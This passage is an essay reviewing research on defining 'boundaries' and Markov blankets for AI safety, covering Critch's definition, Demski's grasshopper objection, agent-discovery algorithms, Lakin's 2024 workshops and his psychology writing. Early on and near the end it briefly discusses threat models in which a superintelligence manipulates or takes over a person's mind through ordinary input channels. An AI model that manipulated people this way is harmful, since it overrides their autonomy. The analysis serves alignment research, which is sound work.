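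Dalcy allowed that there might be one true distribution for our physical world that everyone could arrive at. If not, Dalcy proposed counting a situation only if some stable mechanism, such as a gun that fires in random directions, could bring it about. The boundary could then be tested by intervening on those mechanisms. This seems right to me, and it is important for safety because an AI that estimated infiltration from the past would have seen no examples of an attack nobody had invented yet.

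Even a perfect boundary in Critch's sense leaves the normal channels open. A commenter on Lakin's September 2023 post thought that knowing an attacker could only use those channels did not help very much. The commenter was particularly worried about an attack that no restriction on incoming influence would stop. Someone trying to understand a hostile environment builds a mental model of it, and a detailed enough model may take over their thinking from the inside. With a superintelligence outside, the only responsible course might be to take no input at all for a very long time. Lakin largely agreed about the open channels and hoped that a proposal he had yet to write would deal with them. He held that only the defender can reliably be responsible for preventing such an attack. That offers little protection if, as the commenter said, humans don't understand their own minds well enough to find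 the weak points.

### The grasshopper

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, doubted that Markov blankets could follow anything that moves. Lakin recorded the objection as an imaginary conversation in *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*. In November 2023 Demski published the argument himself and credited it to Sam Eisenstat.

The argument starts from a model whose variables are the physical properties of small regions of space-time, joined by arrows of cause and effect. A Markov blanket in this model is a set of these regions that separates the inside from the outside. Suppose the model includes a grasshopper that may jump left or right, depending on what it sees. A blanket that encloses both possible paths also encloses much empty air, while one that encloses only the places where the grasshopper is certain to be no longer contains it after it jumps.

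Waiting to see which way the grasshopper went doesn't help, because a Markov blanket is a property of the model before its variables are given values. Once all the values are known, all the variables are trivially independent. Building a model with a variable for "the grasshopper", wherever it happens to be, requires having already found the grasshopper, so the blanket isn't needed to identify it.

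Wentworth replied that a blanket need not be a cut through a causal graph. Any random variable will do if the inside and the outside are independent once you know it. The temperature of the grasshopper's surface is such a variable, and its definition applies wherever the grasshopper lands. Wentworth then objected to his own solution, saying that anyone who knows which variables form the blanket presumably already knows where the agent is. Demski defended the solution, arguing that you can know that skin temperature, lighting and so on together form a blanket without knowing where the skin is.

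Demski amended his title to make an exception for blankets that are not causal, and Lakin removed the criticism from his post. Demski's retraction was only partial, however. In a causal graph, every variable has causes and effects, so one can distinguish a boundary's inputs from its outputs. A variable that someone has defined on top of the physics, with no particular relation to the graph, doesn't automatically allow this distinction. Demski had mainly been addressing Critch, who needs the distinction to tell perception from action.

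Another commenter pointed out that Critch's boundary is a function of the state of the world, so it can move with the grasshopper. Demski expected this to be equivalent to Wentworth's answer. Critch's time steps also recover some of the direction, since the state at one moment can affect the next but not the previous one. The exchange therefore doesn't refute Critch's definition, but the definition doesn't give an AI a way to find the right variables.

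*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) offers one method, an algorithm that labels each small element of a system as object, boundary or environment. The labels can change over time, but nothing can pass from environment to object without first being boundary. In a simulation of a burning fuse, the object label moves with the flame even though the material inside it keeps changing. In another simulation, where loose particles gather into something like a cell, the algorithm identifies a nucleus and a membrane.

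The cell also shows a difficulty for anyone who wants to protect a particular individual. When the membrane grows rotating appendages, the algorithm starts treating it as a different object. The method also assumes linear dynamics, and Beck and Ramstead say it can't be relied on for prediction.

### Too many blankets

Letting blankets move adds many more candidates when there were already too many. Beck and Ramstead note that every microscopic element has a blanket at every moment, so having one can't be what makes something an object. They choose the labels that give the most compact description of the whole system. Applied to Newton's cradle, the row of hanging balls that click back and forth, their method most often labels the moving balls as the object. The second most common result labels the stationary balls as the boundary, with the object on one side and the environment on the other.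 Both descriptions are reasonable, but a rule against piercing boundaries would forbid different things under each.

Lakin thinks membranes exist regardless of what anyone prefers. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, a philosophical critique by Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, is a problem for this view, although its target is the neuroscientist Karl Friston. Friston's free energy principle treats anything with a Markov blanket as if it were making inferences about its surroundings. The paper distinguishes "Pearl blankets", which are features of a scientist's model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be real boundaries in the world. The mathematics establishes only Pearl blankets, and Friston blankets need further assumptions. Critch defined boundaries without using Friston's theory, and he rejects its claim that organisms minimise surprise. But he and Lakin also want boundaries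 that are real, so they need a reason for preferring one way of dividing up the world to another.

Pearson (2026) found in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?* that the choice of variables can even reverse the result. He simulated a chemical reaction that produces spots, which feed on a substrate, divide, compete and die. Using about 96,000 observations of individual spots, he examined how much can be learned about the concentration just outside a spot from the average concentration inside it.

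| What one already knows | Remaining dependence between inside and outside (nats) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.075 |
| Flow of chemicals across the boundary | 0.130 |
| Concentrations at the boundary | 0.061 |

A nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits. Knowing what flows across the boundary, which seems like the natural way to separate the two sides, raised the dependence between them by 73%. The flow depends on the difference between inside and outside, so somebody who knows how much heat is escaping through a wall, and then learns that the room is warmer than they thought, can infer that it is warmer outside as well. Knowing the concentrations at the boundary reduced the dependence, but only by about a fifth. A band of the surrounding field about as thick as the spot's radius separated the spot from everything beyond the band, though Pearson says that any short-range field would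 do this.

His test differs slightly from Critch's because it compares inside and outside at the same moment, whereas infiltration is about the next step, and it uses averages where Critch uses the complete state. Some finer description of the spots might still have a good blanket. But the obvious boundary failed even though the spots are about the simplest things anyone could call organisms and the equations of their world are fully known. Possati (2025), in *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization*, replaces the yes-or-no question with a number from 0 to 1 at each point in space for how well a local blanket separates inside from outside. This fits Critch's word "approximate", but somebody would still have to decide how high the number must be before an AI has to respect the boundary.

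### Finding agents by experiment

Lakin suggested that an AI might locate people's Markov blankets by causal discovery, working out what causes what from data or experiments. He had asked a member of the research group behind *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) whether this could work in the real world, and remembered the reply as roughly "yeah possibly".

Kenton and his co-authors define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. Their example is a mouse on a strip of three squares, with cheese in the right-hand square 90% of the time. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, the mouse will start going left if it has a chance to learn this. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly won't change if the pipe gets wider. Their algorithm varies one thing at a time and records which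 variables respond. It then checks whether a variable still responds after the experimenter has cut off its effects. The mouse stops responding to the cheese's location if its choices no longer affect where it goes, which marks the choice as a decision.

Dalcy recommended this kind of experiment as a remedy for Critch's dependence on a chosen distribution, but it doesn't determine where the boundary is. Kenton and colleagues start from a given list of variables and say that what counts as a decision depends on which variables are included. In the experimental framework of *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026), the experimenter likewise specifies the boundary in advance as part of the setup. An AI using the method on people would also have to change the consequences of their actions and see how they reacted, which a rule about boundaries might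 itself forbid.

One of the algorithm's known failures is a problem for AI safety. When a human and a robot assistant share the same goal, the algorithm classifies all their decisions as belonging to one agent. Kenton and colleagues say this error occurs because the case breaks one of their assumptions, and they hope to fix it. Until it is fixed, an AI that used the algorithm to identify people might place itself and its user inside the same boundary.

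Sometimes a group behaves as one agent. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) builds on the same work and counts a group as an agent if treating it as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts what it does. The paper applies this test to a learning system with two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts the reward. Together the two parts are trying to maximise the reward, though neither is on its own. If agents exist at several levels, finding them doesn't settle which ones an AI should protect. Lakin would presumably say the moral patients, but a causal experiment can't identify those.

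The most direct attempt to use Markov blankets to find agents is *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* (December 2025), a LessWrong post with code in Gunnar Zarncke's repository. It starts from recordings of a simulated world that don't label the agents. The program groups variables that share a lot of information and tests whether each group has a blanket, allowing a small amount of leakage. If the test fails, the program tries again with fewer groups. Once the test succeeds, the program sorts each group's variables into inputs, outputs and internal states.

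The program merges agents that share resources or interact, because they are no longer independent enough to pass the test. It also merges agents that do exactly the same thing, such as separate solar panels responding to the same sun. People interact constantly, so the merging of interacting agents is a problem for using the method to protect individuals.

The method does not yet work on real-world data, and the number of combinations it must check grows very fast with the number of variables. It also requires observing an agent's internal states. According to the post, nobody can observe humans this way, but researchers might have access to the internals of powerful AI systems. That would make the method more useful for finding agents inside an AI than for finding the people the AI is supposed to leave alone.

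## The two workshops of 2024 and Lakin's turn to psychology

In November 2023, Lakin invited applications for an in-person workshop on boundaries (Lakin, 2023, *Apply to the Conceptual Boundaries Workshop for AI Safety*). He was looking for people who knew formal computer security, active inference (Friston's account of how organisms act) or gap junctions (the channels through which neighbouring cells exchange molecules). He wanted to know which fields already had a theory of boundaries he could use, and which practical projects could test the approach soonest.

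He also wanted the group to work on two gaps in Critch's mathematics. One was how to state a boundary protocol formally, so that an AI would know when to allow something like surgery. The other was the treatment of time, because Critch's definition assumes a single clock for the whole world. In his dialogue with Chipmonk the following February, davidad called this clearly inadequate and preferred to record only which events can influence which others. Garrabrant wanted to remove clock time from the definition altogether. Lakin's call for applications mentioned "logical time", in which an accurate forecast of a decision comes after the decision it depends on, even if somebody makes the forecast a day earlier. This could matter for an AI that forecasts a person's decision and acts on the forecast before the person has decided.

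### Chefs and cooks

The workshop was meant to lead directly to research. Lakin (2023) planned to bring together "chefs", who had thought about boundaries for a long time, and "cooks", who had time for a new project. Davidad, Critch, Garrabrant and the other chefs would choose directions and hand out projects. If the money had already been raised, the cooks could start immediately instead of waiting for a funder to decide. Lakin suggested $40,000, enough to pay four cooks $10,000 each for a month. One early donor, Austin Chen, thought the idea novel but "very early stage". He gave $1,000 and did not give more because he and Lakin were friends.

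The Conceptual Boundaries Workshop took place in Austin, Texas, from 10 to 12 February 2024, with support from the Foresight Institute, the donor Blake Borgeson and the Long Term Future Fund. Lakin lists thirteen participants, including himself and his co-organiser, Evan Miyazono. The others included Critch, davidad, Garrabrant, Demski and Jeff Beck, who later published the algorithm that follows a burning fuse.

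Miyazono later said this first meeting was meant to give a sense of what one might want to do with boundaries. For the next one, he set aside a large block of time for writing, a lesson he said he had learned from Austin. This suggests the first workshop produced less writing than he wanted.

In January Lakin noticed that the people he had invited all seemed to have research funding already, and he became more interested in paying for a second, larger workshop, which davidad had asked him to plan. He budgeted up to $93,392 for five days at Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley, though he expected to need about $75,000. In February the blogger Scott Alexander gave him $40,000 for boundaries projects and workshops through the ACX Grants programme. Lakin had offered to return the money if the first workshop produced no interesting projects to fund. He eventually spent about three quarters of the grant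 on the second workshop.

### The Mathematical Boundaries Workshop

Lakin and Miyazono organised the April workshop with Manuel Baltieri, who had attended the Austin workshop. They invited people inclined to use mathematics. Miyazono estimated that about 40% of the participants worked in applied category theory, which studies how things combine and relate, and another 40% in artificial life, which studies lifelike behaviour in artificial systems. The rest worked across fields. Few participants had attended the Austin workshop, fewer than the organisers had intended.

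Davidad, the person with the clearest use for a definition of boundaries, couldn't come. The organisers had hoped he would help to moderate. Much of that job fell to Miyazono, who admitted he did not know enough mathematics for it, so Baltieri and Brendan Fong took over. Miyazono wanted a model "opinionated enough to be useful", and he saw that this raised the question of what it should be useful for.

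Lakin announced a five-day workshop, but Miyazono counts four days, from Thursday to Sunday. Lakin's announcement appeared on Thursday 11 April, so the working days were probably 11 to 14 April, and the extra day may have been for arrivals.

On Thursday, participants wanted to keep discussing a talk by Martin Biehl, so they put off splitting into groups until after lunch. One group then looked for a way to specify a thing by the larger wholes it takes part in, instead of by its parts. Another worked on gliders, moving patterns like the one in Dalcy's example. Notes on LocalCharts, a website for mathematical notes, explain that gliders are hard for categorical systems theory because it has no good account of a system that moves through another system, grows inside it, or appears and disappears. Anyone who wants to protect people needs such an account, because people do all of these things.

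Nathaniel Virgo's Friday talk on control theory was so engaging that the participants agreed to spend the rest of the workshop on related ideas. He discussed the good regulator theorem, which is roughly the idea that anything that controls a system well must in some sense be a model of it.

One of Friday's groups tried to generalise a related result, the law of requisite variety, and Biehl wrote up the attempt. Under this law, a controller needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces. If ten disturbances each need a different remedy, a controller with five responses will fail against some of them. The law bears on whether anyone can defend a boundary, though it doesn't define one. A person with a few ways of responding couldn't hold off an AI with thousands of ways to attack, however well mathematicians had defined the person's membrane. That is a reason to take seriously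 Lakin's suggestion of giving people AI assistants for self-defence.

### What "system" means

Friday's other group went through Virgo's talk slowly and wrote down every key word and symbol he used. Sophie Libkind, who described the session for the Topos Institute, found that participants had been interpreting even the simplest of these differently. Virgo had written a map $h: E\times A\to E\times A$, thinking of $E$ and $A$ as ordinary sets, but each listener was translating this into their own favourite mathematics. Their conversations were "fraught and halting" because they were secretly negotiating what words meant. Libkind was happy to negotiate the meanings of "boundary" and "boundary violation" at a workshop on boundaries, but not those of "system" and "dynamics".

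She recommended that the organisers of any further workshop choose the basic definitions in advance, and that participants change them only if they could show that the change was necessary. Her own proposal used Myers's systems theory, in which a system is something that has an interface, roughly a list of the places where it can connect to other systems. An interaction is a pattern for connecting interfaces, and connecting systems this way produces a larger system.

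In a theory of this kind, connected systems affect each other only through their interfaces. If the interface is treated as the boundary, a boundary violation is an influence that goes around the interface, and the theory would need some further way to represent it. Libkind's list of ideas that still needed definitions included time, the state space and "part of the system". Critch's definition depends on all three, since it divides the state of the world into parts and follows them from one moment to the next.

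Saturday was mostly for writing, but a small group discussed nondeterminism, which led to another participant's blog post. In a nondeterministic model, the present state allows several possible next states, and the model need not give their probabilities. This could help with a weakness in Critch's measure, which gives a low score to an influence that is total but rarely used. Under a test of whether something outside could ever change a person's insides by a forbidden route, an attack that happens once in a thousand steps counts in full. But almost any real boundary would fail such a test, which is why Critch had called boundaries approximate.

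The write-ups mostly discuss the prerequisites for defining a boundary violation. The mathematics is respectable, but it is several steps from a specification that an AI could follow.

### Miyazono's assessment

Miyazono thought people were using "boundary" for two things. Some boundaries are physical, or at least separate an agent's body from its environment, and he thought "membranes" was a good name for them. Others separate the conditions in which an agent does well from those in which it does badly. He suggested calling these "margins" or "viability regimes".

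His distinction explains much of the trouble with Lakin's account of safety. A bacterium in a dish without food has an intact membrane but is leaving its viability regime. Davidad was in effect asking for viability regimes to go with the membranes when he asked for separate goals covering food, water and air. Finding a viability regime requires knowing what is good for the creature, rather than where influence flows, which is what finding a membrane requires.

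In another note, Miyazono suggested defining an agent as something whose model becomes more complex as the model covers more of the world, unless you ascribe some purpose or desire to the agent. If that is the best way to pick out agents, an AI might need some idea of what people want just to recognise whom it should protect, and boundaries would be less independent of preferences than Critch had hoped.

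For the next stage, Miyazono proposed a problem connected with davidad's programme at ARIA. He wanted a definition under which identifying a violation in one collection of scientific theories would be enough to identify it in a separate collection that describes the same events. This would have helped davidad, who wanted a rule about boundaries to still hold if the AI's concepts changed. But Miyazono warned that solving the problem could lead well away from Critch's formulation.

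Miyazono, Baltieri and Fong discussed a continuation. One option was to attach a workshop to a conference that most participants would attend anyway, but the category theorists and the artificial-life researchers go to different conferences. Some of the issues came up again when Virgo and Biehl joined a panel at a later workshop in Kyoto. In September 2025, Lakin still counted only two workshops of his own.

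The original plan was to spend all $40,000 of the ACX money on cooks, but Lakin gave away the last $10,100 in three grants. In June 2024 Cederborg received $3,000 to work on definitions of autonomy and boundaries, and in September he published his argument about Steve and the choice of an AI's goals. In July Baltieri received $3,000 to travel from Japan to ILIAD, a conference on the theory of AI alignment. In September Tushant Jha, who had been in Austin, received $4,100 for a project that Lakin wasn't sure he could name.

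### Boundaries between people

Lakin had come to AI from psychology. In *How I turned doing therapy into object-level AI safety research*, which he posted between the two workshops, Lakin (2024) traces his interest to a period of depression in 2022. He was afraid that other people could control him, for example by making him feel bad in ways he couldn't resist. He was also trying, without success, to make people like him. After talking to a counsellor, he concluded that people can't control each other unilaterally, and that there are natural boundaries between them.

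He spent some months developing his own account of these boundaries, because he thought most people who used the word meant preferences. When he explained it to a friend who worked on AI safety, he joked that perhaps an AI should just respect people's natural boundaries too. The friend told him Critch had already written a series about that.

Lakin thought the two subjects had a lot in common. In both, he used Markov blankets and wanted to reduce conflict between agents and keep boundaries separate from preferences. He tells people that they are "a bundle of communication bandwidth", with far more influence over their own arm and mind than anyone else has. He hoped this kind of self-examination would keep producing ideas about AI. Boundaries had helped him with "badness", and he expected that learning more about joy and connection in his own life might help him formalise "goodness" as well.

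Lakin found it reassuring that other people *can't* reach inside him and control how he feels. This may be roughly true of people, who have similar abilities and can only guess at each other's thoughts, but AI safety researchers worry about a system that can control people in this way. Lakin had recognised this in the dialogue with davidad, when he said that the abstraction falls apart if you can simulate somebody's brain. Somebody would therefore have to build and defend the boundary between a person and a superintelligence, rather than accept it as a fact, as people can with each other.

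A commenter asked where the boundary would be if several people were stuck on an island with limited food. Some of them could starve even if nobody controlled anyone else's arm or read anyone's mind.

### *The Courage to be Disliked*

Lakin's fullest later statement of the psychological idea is *Rewriting The Courage to be Disliked* (Lakin, 2025), a review of a Japanese self-help bestseller based on Alfred Adler's psychology. He says he read the book more than seven times in four years. One of its main ideas is the "separation of tasks", which means dealing with your own tasks and leaving other people's to them. Lakin found the book's explanation so muddled that he missed the idea the first four times he read it.

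In Lakin's own version, each adult can fully control only their own behaviour and fully read only their own mind. He had already added this division to his 2023 compilation, and he refers readers who want more rigour to his posts on Markov blankets. He had taken the same attitude in the 2024 discussion of piercing, when he said that a distracted person should usually become less distractible before blaming the speaker.

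One reader asked whose natural task it is to vacuum a room in a house two people share. Knowing who controls which arm doesn't answer that. The two people have to agree on a rule, much as Lakin had to appeal to law when he discussed whether a membrane includes a person's house.

Lakin also reported that teaching the idea had failed. For six months he tried to explain the separation of tasks to "a bunch of smart friends", who liked it and could repeat it accurately but forgot it as soon as they were in a real conflict. He came to think that people have to feel secure first. If only one person could give you food, he wrote, you would do everything you could to stop that person from disliking you. So he turned to helping people "unlearn" their insecurities, and found that they then began separating tasks without any explanation. As evidence he links to an interview with one man more than 18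 months later, which is encouraging but isn't enough to tell how often the method works.

The food example fits the AI that automates the whole economy, though Lakin doesn't apply it to AI. By his account, people who depended on such an AI would find it very hard to act as separate agents.

Lakin says that dozens of people, perhaps hundreds, have objected to his claims about autonomy, and that most of the objections seem to come from emotional insecurity. This is a weak reply, because it would apply equally well to a good objection and requires him to know what the objectors are thinking and feeling. The reader who asked about vacuuming made a similar point about the book's claim that emotional problems often have hidden functions. He or she thought people should apply the claim only to themselves, because someone else can't see the feelings involved and may insist on a wrong explanation.

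### Why he stopped, and what he has said since

In a comment on donations to AI safety, Lakin wrote that he stopped working in the field because he found the work very difficult to justify financially outside a frontier lab. He added that it is emotionally hard to believe AI safety is so important when it often doesn't pay. He did not say he had lost confidence in boundaries, and his later writing suggests he hadn't. He now describes himself as a "deep unlearning researcher".

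Since then he has mostly pointed people to the earlier work. In December 2024 he linked to his dialogue with davidad in a comment on a review of technical AI safety research. He linked to it again in July 2025 in a comment on Eric Neyman's proposal for a night-watchman AI, where he also mentioned the broader work on boundaries and the deontic sufficiency hypothesis but didn't say how either would change the proposal.

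Neyman (2025), in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, arrived at the idea without knowing that davidad had discussed it in 2022. His watchman has a narrower job than davidad's. It would prevent invasions, large-scale bioterrorism and the construction of rival superintelligences, but leave individual murders to the police, so it would not need a mathematical definition of a person's boundary. The great powers would negotiate its duties in advance. They might include an exception allowing China to invade Taiwan, which Neyman would regret but might accept to secure an agreement.

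A commenter doubted that anyone could write such rules without loopholes, and asked what the watchman should do if China sent police officers to Taiwan to make arrests. National borders are among Critch's examples of boundaries. But the watchman could not tell from a causal model whether the officers were crossing a border or travelling within their own country, even if the model showed exactly how people, goods and orders moved across the Taiwan Strait.
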